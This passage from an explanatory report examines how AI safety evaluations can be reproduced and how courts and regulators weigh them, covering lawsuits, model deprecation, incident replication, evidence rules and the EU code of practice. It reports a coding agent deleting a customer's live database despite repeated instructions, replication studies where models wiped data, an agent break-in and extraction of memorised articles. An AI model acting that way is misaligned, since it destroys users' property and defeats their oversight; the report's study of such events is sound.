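Some of the other figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports a rate of 0.000002 percent for The Intercept, one of the publishers. That is 1 in 50 million, so the expert must have divided by something other than the 20 million conversations. The clean result on 68,000 answers covers only 710 articles. If each answer counted as a separate trial, the zero-failure bound would put the rate below about 1 in 23,000. But if a model that doesn't repeat an article the first time will almost never repeat it later, the result is closer to 710 trials, and the bound is about 1 in 240.

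The most surprising difference is between the two sides' adversarial tests. The publishers' experts extracted less than 4.4 percent of the text from less than 2.6 percent of the articles, or at most about 0.1 percent of the average article. OpenAI's own expert extracted 2.3 percent, roughly twenty times as much. That expert tested only 19 articles, so one or two that the model had memorized well could account for much of the gap. The expert also used about 500 prompts per article, and the publishers' experts probably used far fewer. A reader who had seen only one side's test would have a poor idea of how much text a determined person can extract.

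Opponents also look for flaws that a neutral reader wouldn't think to check. OpenAI says it discovered that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded, without disclosing it, one of the main studies the plaintiffs cited. The plaintiffs withdrew the study after the court granted OpenAI's motion in October 2026. Before that, a reader could have taken it for independent research. The publishers also asked the court, in July 2026, to penalise OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training data (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

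Questioning under oath can reveal how little a company knows about its own tests. In January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned an OpenAI engineer chosen to speak for the company on its efforts to prevent repetition. He could not estimate how many evaluations OpenAI had run on its filter. Wang (2026) found in an *Opinion & Order* that he had prepared for only two to five hours and had spoken to nobody except his lawyers, and that OpenAI's lawyer had objected more than 200 times. The plaintiffs got another three and a half hours to question him, and Wang postponed any decision on penalties.

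If a company doesn't know how many tests it ran, nobody can correct its published results for selective reporting. Ordinary outside evaluators can ask for the number, but they can't make the company answer. In a lawsuit, the witness a company chooses to testify for it must make a good-faith effort to find out, and a judge can treat "I don't know" as the company's binding answer.

The parties can also agree on a method before anyone sees the results. In the Times case, they agreed to search OpenAI's training data for articles by web address and by matching six-word sequences. As Cen and colleagues point out, this will miss some paraphrased articles and some copies on other websites, but neither side can change the rule after seeing the results. In the chatbot case, the two experts could draw 2,000 real questions at random from the August log, put them to a preserved copy of the August model,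 and have doctors grade the answers without knowing which side had hired them. The disagreement between 30 dangerous answers and none would mostly disappear, or at least the experts would have to explain it.

If the sides can't agree, an American federal judge can appoint a neutral expert. In the 1990s, thousands of women claimed that silicone breast implants had given them immune system diseases, and each side had its own scientists. In 1996 the judge coordinating the federal cases appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported two years later that the evidence did not support a link. Judges rarely appoint experts, because it is slow and expensive and because a jury may defer to whichever expert the judge chose. Court-appointed experts can also make mistakes, so the rules allow both sides to question them under oath.

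Much of this evidence never becomes public. The parties redact their filings, and companies often settle once a court orders disclosure and the flaws come out. A settlement can compensate the injured user while the chatbot's other users never learn what the experts found.

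## Can someone else run the evaluation again?

In the lawsuit over the health chatbot, one expert reported 30 dangerous answers to 1,000 questions and the other reported none. A third expert could try to settle the disagreement by reproducing the results, but "reproducing" can mean any of four different tasks.

| Job | What it needs | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore the saved answers | The answers and the scoring rules | The expert graded them as reported | Whether the chatbot would give them again |
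| Rerun the same test on the same snapshot | The snapshot, settings, questions, harness and scorer | The result wasn't a fluke or a recording error | Whether the test asked the right questions |
| Run a new test on the same snapshot | The snapshot and its settings | The conclusion doesn't depend on the original questions | Which test to believe if they disagree |
| Run the old test on a later version | The questions, harness and scorer | Whether the later version has the problem | Whether the earlier version had it |

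Rescoring takes little work and can uncover mistakes. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) reanalyzed a ranking of eight language models by how consistently they described the structure of a prompt, without taking any new measurements. Switching between two equally defensible ways of merging the data changed four of the eight rows. When Sarkar resampled the prompts, the worst model stayed last 99 percent of the time, but the best model stayed first only 68 percent of the time.

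But rescoring can't show what a model would do if someone asked it again. When Sarkar ran each of 127 combinations of model and prompt two to five times, the model found the same set of parts every time in only 35 of them.

A new test is the most useful when the original questions may be flawed, since a rerun would repeat any blind spot in them.

A company can most easily let others run the old test on the current version of its chatbot. If that version fails, the earlier one probably had the problem too. A pass is much weaker evidence about the earlier version, because the company may have fixed the chatbot since.

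### What breaks a rerun

It may be impossible to rerun an evaluation because the model has been withdrawn. Four of the eight models that Sarkar tested disappeared from their commercial host within ten weeks, so nobody can now run the study as written. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), researchers judged only five of 69 studies fit for reproduction and could not completely reproduce any of the five. The causes included withdrawn models, missing instructions and code that no longer ran.

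A model can also change while its name stays the same. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026) describes a translation study in which a hosted Google model began spending its output allowance on reasoning. With identical code and prompts, the average output fell from 244 characters to 34, and 185 of 300 outputs came back empty. In a safety test, a careless scorer might count the empty outputs as refusals and conclude that the model had become much safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of missing answers separately for this reason.

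Companies often give a model hidden instructions (a system prompt) or add filters that block a question before the model sees it. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested how models respond to 141 biology prompts. Rewording the framing changed refusal rates by 27 to 87 percentage points for other companies' models but by less than 7 for Anthropic's, which the researchers read as a sign of filtering outside the model. If Anthropic changed such a filter, a rerun could give a different result even if the model stayed the same. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to software developers (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders could still question the model, but not the product that ChatGPT's users had talked to.

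Models also choose their words partly at random. Testers used to limit this by setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed that setting from the October 2026 version of its developer interface, and its newer models had already rejected any value except the default. Even a temperature of zero doesn't remove all the variation. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models grade the same answers ten times at temperature zero. The main judge changed about 5 percent of its verdicts between runs, while the most consistent model changed 0.13 percent. Ayyagari suspects the cause is rounding errors that depend on which other users' requests the hardware is processing at the same time, but did not test this.

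Differences between runs mostly cancel out in a total. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged judge model on fixed answers. The overall score moved by about a point, but 21.2 percent of the individual outcomes changed. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scored identical outputs three times and found almost no variation, but it compared averages. A third expert could therefore confirm the chatbot's failure rate more easily than what it tells a particular user, and the injured user's case depends on the latter.

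Replacing the judge model can change the results more than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should beat the other. Twelve pairs came out as expected in every run of the main judge, but only eight did so with every judge that assessed them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) suggests that judges are less reliable on subjective criteria and nuanced kinds of harm. The company hosting a judge may also update it without changing its name, so *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) collected new control runs when it extended its tests.

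An AI agent's result also depends on the websites and software it uses. If the chatbot copied a wrong dose from a web page that has since been corrected, the same chatbot will now pass. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic avoided this problem in one evaluation by using a fixed index of about 100,000 web documents that people had checked.

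Published questions can leak into the training data of later models, which may then pass because they have memorised the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index of company transparency that found no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Reruns also cost money. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), researchers needed more than 3,000 requests to repeat two parts of one study, and they had to finish the runs on one Anthropic model before Anthropic withdrew it. If doctors have to grade the answers, their time will usually cost more than the computing.

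| What can change | What to preserve |
|---|---|
| The model | The snapshot, or at least its exact version name and the test dates |
| Hidden instructions and filters | The system prompt, and the version and settings of each filter |
| Random sampling and hardware | Sampling settings, hardware and software details, and the output of every repeated run |
| Tools and websites | Copies of the web pages and the exact versions of the tools |
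| The judge model | Its snapshot and instructions, and a set of answers graded by people |
| Leaked questions | Some unpublished questions, and the publication date of the others |
| The cost | A harness that strangers can run, and the original bill |

### When a failure doesn't come back

Companies sometimes answer a reported failure by saying they could not reproduce it. How much weight that reply deserves depends on how many times they tried.

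Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous dose 3 times in 1,000, and the company asks it the same question 200 times. The chance of seeing no dangerous answer is 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 55 percent, even though the report was correct. With 1,000 reruns, the chance falls to 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent.

A regulator who was 90 percent sure of the reported rate, and thought the chatbot never made this error if that rate was wrong, should still be about 83 percent sure after 200 reruns without the error, but only about 31 percent sure after 1,000.

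Even 1,000 reruns may be too few, because the reported rate is uncertain. If the original tester saw three failures in 1,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.7 per 1,000. At the bottom of that range, 1,000 reruns would have a 54 percent chance of producing no failures, and the company would need about 4,800 to bring that chance below 5 percent. People are also more likely to report a problem if they happened to see it more often than usual, so the true rate is more likely to be below the reported one than above it.

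A successful reproduction needs far fewer attempts. One dangerous answer in 200 reruns would show that the failure is real, provided that the company used the August version and the user's exact words, since correcting the spelling would make it a new test.

### How long companies keep old models

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, so outsiders can no longer use Anthropic's own service to test the two models in METR's first review of Anthropic's sabotage risks. On 30 November it retired Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test. Some cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models set their own retirement dates, so a retired model may remain available elsewhere for a while. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired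 models for comparative studies.

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down its main models and at least three months' notice for specialised ones, unless a safety or compliance concern requires it to move faster. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on 11 December 2026, and the remaining text versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. These periods give customers time to move their software to a new model, but they are short compared with a lawsuit such as The New York Times' case against OpenAI, which is nearly three years old.

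A company can withdraw a model from public use and still keep its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that it puts to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic still withdraws old models because the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI makes no such promise in its deprecation policy.

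In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's pledge to preserve model weights for going beyond anything he had seen at other labs, but said people still needed practical access to old models. The pledge also doesn't mention system prompts, filters or harnesses, and it gives outside evaluators no right to use what Anthropic keeps, so an evaluator who wanted to test Opus 4 today would have to ask Anthropic for access.

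### Rebuilding a live event

Nobody can rerun the break-in at Hugging Face, because that would mean attacking a real company again, and OpenAI has locked away the model that most of the agents used. Ordinary incidents are also hard to rerun, because the website has changed, the user has moved on and the company has fixed the fault.

Investigators can still build a copy of the situation and see whether the same thing happens in it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, did this for 96 reported incidents. They treated each report as a claim that some hazard in the agent's surroundings caused the harm. For each one, AI agents built two offline copies of the surroundings, one with the hazard and one without it but otherwise the same. The researchers then ran current models many times in both copies and compared how often harm occurred:

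τ = P(harm | do(hazard)) − P(harm | do(no hazard))

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of waiting for it to occur. If τ is above zero, the hazard makes harm more likely.

In one of the incidents, in July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it many times to change nothing without permission. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. Current models wiped the data in about half of the sessions in the copy with the shared database, but left it intact in all 15 sessions in the copy with a temporary database.

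Across all the incidents, Wang and colleagues reproduced the reported harm in 89 percent of 108 attempts. The five models they tested made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent of sessions without it.

These results show that the reported cause is enough to make current models do harm, but not that it caused the original event. Wang and colleagues could not see the companies' logs, and where a report left out the model or its instructions, they used neutral defaults. The copies are also only as accurate as the reports. The team had to correct 76 of its 253 incident records, and sources contradicted two others. One headline attributed the deletion of a season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster's investigation found that people were responsible.

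A short rebuild in which nothing goes wrong is only weak evidence of safety. According to Wang and colleagues, 15 harmless sessions are still compatible with a harm rate of about 20 percent, and 30 with about 11 percent.

The advantage of an offline copy over the original event is that anyone can use it again. Each copy cost about $3.28 to build, and the researchers put the cost of running the whole set on a new model at between $0.54 and $47. But they have published the copies, so future models may learn from them during training, which would make a good score weaker evidence of safety.

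### Can the records explain a score?

If nobody can rerun a test, an outsider may still be able to work out from its records why an agent acted as it did. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (July 2026), Oleg Solozobov, an independent researcher, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose two tests both report that a safeguard stopped an agent from sending a payment. If one kept the agent's actions, the rule that applied and everything the monitor received, while the other kept only the word "blocked", an outsider could check only the first result.

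Solozobov's metric asks whether the records would let an outsider recover eight things:

1. what the agent did
2. what permission it had
3. what the monitor saw
4. which policy was in force
5. which agent or person was responsible
6. whether someone could replay the decision under different conditions
7. whether the evidence is enough to decide the particular claim
8. whether the model might have noticed that it was in a test

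Each gets a score between 0 and 1, the share of the necessary records that survive. Permission requires four records: the action requested, the verdict, the rule and the authority behind it. A log with only the request and the verdict scores 0.5. The overall score is the lowest of the scores that the claim depends on, because a perfect record of the agent's actions can't make up for a missing record of what the monitor saw.

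To replay a decision, an evaluator would need the exact model version, the full input, the sampling settings or known limits on the randomness, what the monitor was shown, the permissions and policy, and a way to recreate the agent's environment.

Solozobov demonstrated a simpler version of the metric on four existing records. It averages twelve checks, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1, instead of using the lowest-score rule. Two real public records of agents at work each scored 0.458, but for different reasons. One didn't identify any scorer or monitor, and the other recorded messages and tool use incompletely. A log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, scored 0.667, and an example that Solozobov made by hand scored 0.833. None of the four met all the replay requirements that the simpler version could check.

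The demonstration shows that a checklist can tell sparse records from fuller ones. Solozobov did not run any models or replay any decisions, and no one else validated Solozobov's list of necessary records. Two of the twelve checks can earn points from information that isn't in the agent's records. The people who published the public records never meant them as safety evidence, so the low scores are not a criticism of them. Above all, the metric measures whether someone could reconstruct a decision, not whether the decision was right. A better trial would give investigators high-scoring and low-scoring records of the same known failure and see whether the fuller ones led them to the right cause.

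There is some evidence that the choice of records affects the verdict. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, used language models to grade 30 public agent programs on an eight-level scale. 27 of the 30 programs got the same level when the models judged the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed.

### A proposed standard for NeurIPS

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, make reproducibility a condition of publication for papers claiming that a highly capable model is safe enough to release, is below some danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. They describe an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the largest consequences are the hardest to check. A paper on image recognition usually comes with its code and test images, but a claim that a model poses little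 risk of helping someone build a weapon may come with only a paragraph of prose.

Vishwarupe and colleagues' main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and an updated risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk report and relied heavily on its own methods to measure the model's abilities. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that even under the most cooperative disclosure they could find, third parties could not reproduce the claims that mattered for safety.

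That conclusion is fair for reruns of Anthropic's tests, but it understates the value of the AI Security Institute's evaluation. The institute ran its own test of the model's hacking abilities, and the results can support or undermine Anthropic's conclusions without access to Anthropic's questions. Time for further tests may be limited, because Anthropic deprecated the model on 9 June, though it has not yet announced a retirement date.

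Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim and state which version they tested, in what environment, with which safeguards switched on, and what remained uncertain. Each claim would then go into one of three tiers:

| Tier | What the authors share | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Questions, code, scoring rules and exact version, enough for anyone to rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
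| Controlled | The same kind of material, with a confidential panel, plus a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Only a description, with the reasons for secrecy | Background, not grounds for releasing a model |

The restricted tier is the best idea in the proposal because it lets authors keep information secret but limits what they can use the resulting claim to support. For example, if a company reported that 90 days of monitoring found no increase in incidents, it could mention this in its paper but couldn't use it to argue that release was justified.

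The plan starts with five extra questions on the conference's checklist. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would examine at most five papers, which would take 40 to 60 hours each. That is enough time to read the materials and find obvious gaps, but probably too little to rerun a large evaluation.

A conference can set rules only for the papers it receives, which weakens the proposal. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that AI companies want the prestige of peer review. Some do, but Anthropic published the Mythos documents itself, so the rule would not have applied to the proposal's main example.

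### Dangerous tests and secret questions

Publishing a test can be dangerous. For example, detailed questions about making a pathogen, along with the correct answers, would help someone trying to make one. Keeping questions private also keeps them out of training data, so they stay useful for longer.

Both objections are good reasons not to publish everything online, but they don't justify keeping a test from every outsider. A bad question or a faulty scorer can also go unnoticed for years if only the people who made the test ever see it.

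One option is a sealed test set, in which the evaluator keeps the questions private but publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the question file. Changing even one question changes the hash, so anyone who later gets permission to rerun the test can check that the questions are the originals. The evaluator can also publish a random sample so that readers can judge the questions' quality. If one question in ten were flawed, a sample of 30 would include at least one flawed question about 96 percent of the time. The seal is weaker when the model runs on the company's own computers, because the company receives every question during the test. The evaluator would then need a binding promise that the company won't keep the questions or train on them.

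Another option is to let a trusted third party rerun the evaluation. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a network of hosts that includes government AI safety institutes, METR and university laboratories. The conference would assign each paper to a host, so that authors couldn't choose a lenient one, and would keep records of who had looked at the material. Reviewers would have to step aside if they had collaborated with the company in the past five years. In such a small field, that could exclude many of the people who know most, such as METR's staff.

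The last is an escrowed snapshot, a copy of the model kept on agreed terms so that evaluators can test it later. Handing the weights to an outside body gives thieves another place to steal them from. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) notes that researchers who study AI itself say they need access to weights and training data, while OpenAI and Anthropic say restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse.

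In a safer version, the company would keep the weights and give the outside body only their hash. It would promise to load the model for approved evaluators for a fixed number of years, and the outside body would check the hash each time. The company would also have to keep the system prompt and filters used in deployment. This would cost much less than keeping every old model publicly available. OpenAI already tells developers that some may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, so reloading an old model for an evaluator looks feasible.

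## What do courts and regulators accept as safety evidence?

Tests on even a perfectly preserved copy of the August chatbot will help the injured user only if a judge lets an expert tell the jury about them. In American federal courts, that decision depends mainly on Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers expert testimony. Many state courts apply similar rules, but others, including New York's, mainly consider whether specialists generally accept the expert's method. Regulators have no equivalent of Rule 702. They mostly rely on the developer's own account of its tests, and only some laws also call for an outsider's account.

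### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

According to the text in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a qualified expert may testify if the side calling the expert shows the judge that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
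4. The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The drafters added the "more likely than not" wording in 2023. They explained in their notes that many courts had let juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied the method properly, questions the judge should have settled before admitting the testimony. Once the judge is satisfied, any remaining criticism affects only the weight of the evidence. For instance, an expert who has enough data but hasn't read every relevant study can still testify.

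Courts usually start with five factors to judge reliability, which the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The table applies them to the user's expert, who asked the health chatbot 1,000 questions and reported 30 dangerous answers.

| Daubert factor | What the judge would want to know |
|---|---|
| Testing | Can the company's expert put the same questions to the August version and check the count? |
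| Peer review and publication | Has the expert published the method for choosing questions and grading answers? |
| Error rate | How often does the grader call a safe answer dangerous, or a dangerous one safe? |
| Standards and controls | Did the expert fix the questions and grading rules before seeing any answers? |
| General acceptance | Do other evaluators use this method to answer this kind of question? |

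The error rate here is how often the testing method misjudges an answer, not how often the chatbot gives a dangerous one. Suppose a language model graded about 1,000 of the chatbot's answers and flagged 30 as dangerous. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers, about 10 of the 30 are false alarms. If it wrongly flags 3 percent, it would flag about 30 answers even if every answer were safe. An expert who never compared the grader's judgments with doctors' can't tell which is the case.

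General acceptance depends on what the expert wants to prove. Evaluators widely accept red-teaming as a way to find failures, but they have no agreed method for converting a red team's success rate into the rate that ordinary users experience. The judge might therefore admit only part of the testimony. According to the 2023 notes, an expert's opinion must not go beyond what the method can support. If the user's expert wrote the 1,000 questions to provoke mistakes, the expert could testify that the August chatbot was capable of recommending a double dose, but not that 3 percent of users received dangerous advice.

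Judges also consider whether an expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations. If a chatbot gave a wrong dose, for example, the expert should have checked whether the error came from the model or from a web page it copied.

The company's expert, who found no dangerous answers, may well testify too. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, cautions against preferring one valid scientific theory over another and tells judges to admit conflicting opinions that each meet the standard. The drafters of Rule 702 also noted in 2000 that courts rarely rejected expert testimony. The jury could therefore hear one expert say that the chatbot failed 30 times in 1,000 and another say that it never failed, with the judge having found both experts reliable.

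A judge's decision to admit a test is therefore modest evidence that the test was sound. If judges admitted 95 percent of sound tests and 60 percent of unsound ones, for example, learning that a judge admitted a test would raise the odds that it was sound by a factor of about 1.6.

### Research that came before the lawsuit

The *Daubert* case produced another factor that applies directly to tests commissioned for a dispute. Two children born with limb defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that about 17.5 million pregnant American women took between 1957 and 1982. Every published study had concluded that the drug did not cause birth defects. The families' experts relied on reanalyses of those studies, animal experiments and the drug's chemical similarity to substances suspected of causing birth defects.

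After the Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995) that "one very significant fact" was whether an expert's opinion grew out of research done independently of the litigation. An expert who wrote up findings before being hired has less room to tailor them to a client. Ordinary research must also satisfy the people who fund and supervise it, and usually only a few scientists study a particular question, so lawyers can't easily shop for one who will give the answer they want. None of the families' experts had studied Bendectin's effect on limbs before being hired to testify.

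Kozinski allowed experts who had not done such research to cite peer review as evidence that their work was sound. Without either, they could explain precisely how they reached their conclusions and point to an objective source, such as a textbook or a professional association's policy, to show that at least a recognised minority of scientists work that way. The families' experts had offered only their qualifications, conclusions and assurances.

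In 2000 the drafters of Rule 702 included independence from litigation in a list of additional factors, but wrote that no single factor is necessarily decisive. They also mentioned an exception for fields such as forensic science, whose main purpose is to produce evidence for courts. The National Law Review's *Daubert Exclusion* (2017) describes *Wendell v. GlaxoSmithKline*, in which a trial judge excluded two highly qualified experts partly because they formed their opinions for the lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, noting that nothing requires an expert to develop an opinion independently of litigation. The suspected link between the drugs and the disease was so new that nobody had done animal or population studies, and the first people injured would never win a case if they had to wait for the research.

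That argument applies well to AI cases. The August chatbot was on sale for a few months, and probably nobody outside the company studied its dosing advice before the injury. If a judge accepted only research done before the injury, the company's own studies would be the only admissible ones.

The user's expert could still get some of the benefit by running a test that someone else designed and published before the dispute. The expert could not have shaped the questions or scoring, but the user's lawyers could run several published tests and use only the worst result.

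Research can be independent of a lawsuit even when the researcher has an interest in the results. A developer's research counts as independent of a lawsuit if it came first, even if the developer hoped to use it to sell the product. Most of the studies that the *Pickett* court discounted could have passed Kozinski's test, because their author's interest in the DNA program was unrelated to any particular trial.

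The Bendectin families finally lost for a different reason. The court held that they needed evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk of limb defects. Suppose 10 in 100,000 people accidentally overdose on painkillers each year, and 15 in 100,000 of the chatbot's users do. Even if the chatbot caused all five extra overdoses, it caused only a third of its users' overdoses, so any particular one probably had another cause. Failure rates and benchmark scores have the same problem when a claimant uses them to prove the cause of an individual injury. The injured user's own conversation avoids this problem because it contains the advice he followed.

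### Logs and business records

The rule against hearsay can exclude a log even if it contains the best evidence in the case. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception for business records. The company must show that someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time of the events, and that the business regularly made and kept such records. An employee who knows the system can testify to this or sign a certificate. The court can still exclude the record if the other side shows that its source, or the way someone prepared it, makes it untrustworthy.

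Much of an AI log may not need the business-records exception, because hearsay is a statement by a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a marker and coordinates on a Google Earth image were not hearsay if the program had placed them automatically. The chatbot's answers are similar, so the side that offers them has to show that the logging system works properly but doesn't have to produce an author for cross-examination. But doctors judged that 30 of the 40 spring alerts were dangerous advice, so the company would need the exception, which covers opinions and diagnoses, to use their verdicts.

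Admissibility also depends on who offers the record. A party's own statements, including those its employees make about their work, aren't hearsay when the opponent offers them. The injured user can introduce the company's log, and even the memo its staff wrote in October after the lawyers called, unless the memo is protected as preparation for litigation. The company would have trouble introducing the same memo, as the railroad did with its own engineer's account in *Palmer v. Hoffman*. The last condition of Rule 803(6), on untrustworthy preparation, now deals with that problem. Treating the two sides differently is sensible because few companies invent evidence against themselves.

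Scheduled reviews are a less clear case. The doctors who grade the chatbot every January and July make regular records, but their grades are expert opinions, so a judge may well want one of them to testify under Rule 702. If that doctor had worked for the company for years before the accident, the factor on independence from litigation would favour admitting the testimony.

### Official investigations and private ones

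Rule 803(8) admits the factual findings of a legally authorised investigation by a public office in a civil case, unless the opponent shows that the findings are untrustworthy. In *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988), a Navy investigator had written that pilot error was the most probable cause of a training crash that killed two people. The Supreme Court held that the rule could cover such conclusions as well as facts, provided they were based on a factual investigation and were trustworthy. Judges assessing trustworthiness can consider how soon the investigation took place, how skilled the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether the investigator had a motive to slant the report, such as the prospect of litigation in *Palmer v. Hoffman*.

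METR and Redwood Research are not public offices, so their report on the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't qualify. The UK's AI Security Institute has a better claim because it is a government body. But its report on Claude Mythos 5 examined a test the institute had run itself, and an American judge would have to decide whether that was a legally authorised investigation.

Investigators who have no official status can still influence a case through Rule 703. If experts in a field would reasonably rely on certain material, as a doctor relies on a nurse's notes, an expert may base an opinion on it even if the court would exclude it. A computer scientist testifying about OpenAI's models might rely on the METR report in this way. But the side calling the expert may disclose otherwise inadmissible material to the jury only if its value in helping the jury evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs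 its prejudicial effect.

A trustworthy official report can also be inadmissible. A federal statute bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages over the accidents they cover, although the board's regulations allow the use of its investigators' factual reports. The statute keeps the board's conclusions from determining who pays damages, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to cooperate. If lawmakers set up a similar body for AI incidents, they would have to choose between letting claimants use its conclusions and encouraging companies to cooperate with it.

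### Repairs made after the injury

If the company fixes the chatbot's dosing filter in September, Rule 407 bars the user from using the repair to prove that the company was negligent, or that the August version was defective or needed a warning. Without this rule, companies might delay repairs to avoid looking guilty. The user could still use the repair for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim by the company that no better filter was possible in August.

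Rule 407 protects only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit, so a court could admit evidence of a repair made in July in response to other users' complaints. Several federal courts have held that the rule doesn't cover the investigation that led to a repair. In those courts, the jury could read the engineers' finding that the filter ignored misspelled brand names, but couldn't hear that the company then fixed the filter.

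AI companies repair their products by releasing new versions, so a test done for a lawsuit may not cover the version at issue. For example, a user might sue over a chatbot's answers in August, and the company might release a repaired version in September. If the company's expert tests the chatbot in October and finds no dangerous answers, that result is weak evidence of how it behaved in August. The user's lawyers would want to tell the jury about the repair, and a judge would probably let them, since the result would otherwise be misleading.

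### Proposed Rule 707

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. The rule covers evidence that an AI system produces, rather than the testing of AI systems. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of a diagnostic program's report that a doctor missed an illness. Rule 702 would apply if a human expert gave that opinion, but a party that submitted only the program's printed report might avoid it. The proposed rule would close this gap by applying Rule 702's four conditions to the printout.

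In an injury case, the user usually offers a chatbot's answer, such as "take eight tablets," to show that the chatbot gave it, not that eight tablets is a safe dose. The user therefore does not need to prove that the chatbot is reliable.

Rule 707 would matter when someone offers an AI system's evaluation as evidence without an expert. If the user's lawyers had a language model grade 1,000 answers and offered its scores this way, they would have to show that the grading was reliable. The same would apply to the analysis GPT-5.6 Sol produced for METR and Redwood Research. When an expert relies on a model's analysis, Rule 702 already applies.

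Some public commenters thought that the rule would also cover ordinary evidence, such as location data, or that poorer litigants couldn't afford the technical experts it would require. Others thought the problem was urgent, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee responsible for the evidence rules discussed a revised draft, which its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, sets out in full in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

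The draft's explanatory note is the closest the federal evidence rules have come to recognising independent AI evaluation. Under it, judges would consider whether "entities independent of the developer" have evaluated the system, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it, for example through a research licence. They would also consider whether the system has been validated in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether its output can be reproduced or audited. A judge applying these factors would have found it hard to refuse the *Chubbs* defendant access to TrueAllele's code.

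The note isn't law and may never become law. The committee decided in May not to publish the revised draft for comment, and in June the body above it sent the proposal back for study. On 15 October the committee heard from panels of experts. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. On 3 November, Overley wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

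### The EU's code of practice

Regulators want evidence before anyone sues, usually from the developer. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance some other way.

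The safety chapter sets the strictest requirements for outside evaluation of any text in this group. Besides running their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

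The second exception is realistic in a field with so few evaluators. It also gives a company a reason to define "qualified" narrowly, although a regulator could ask to see the call for applicants.

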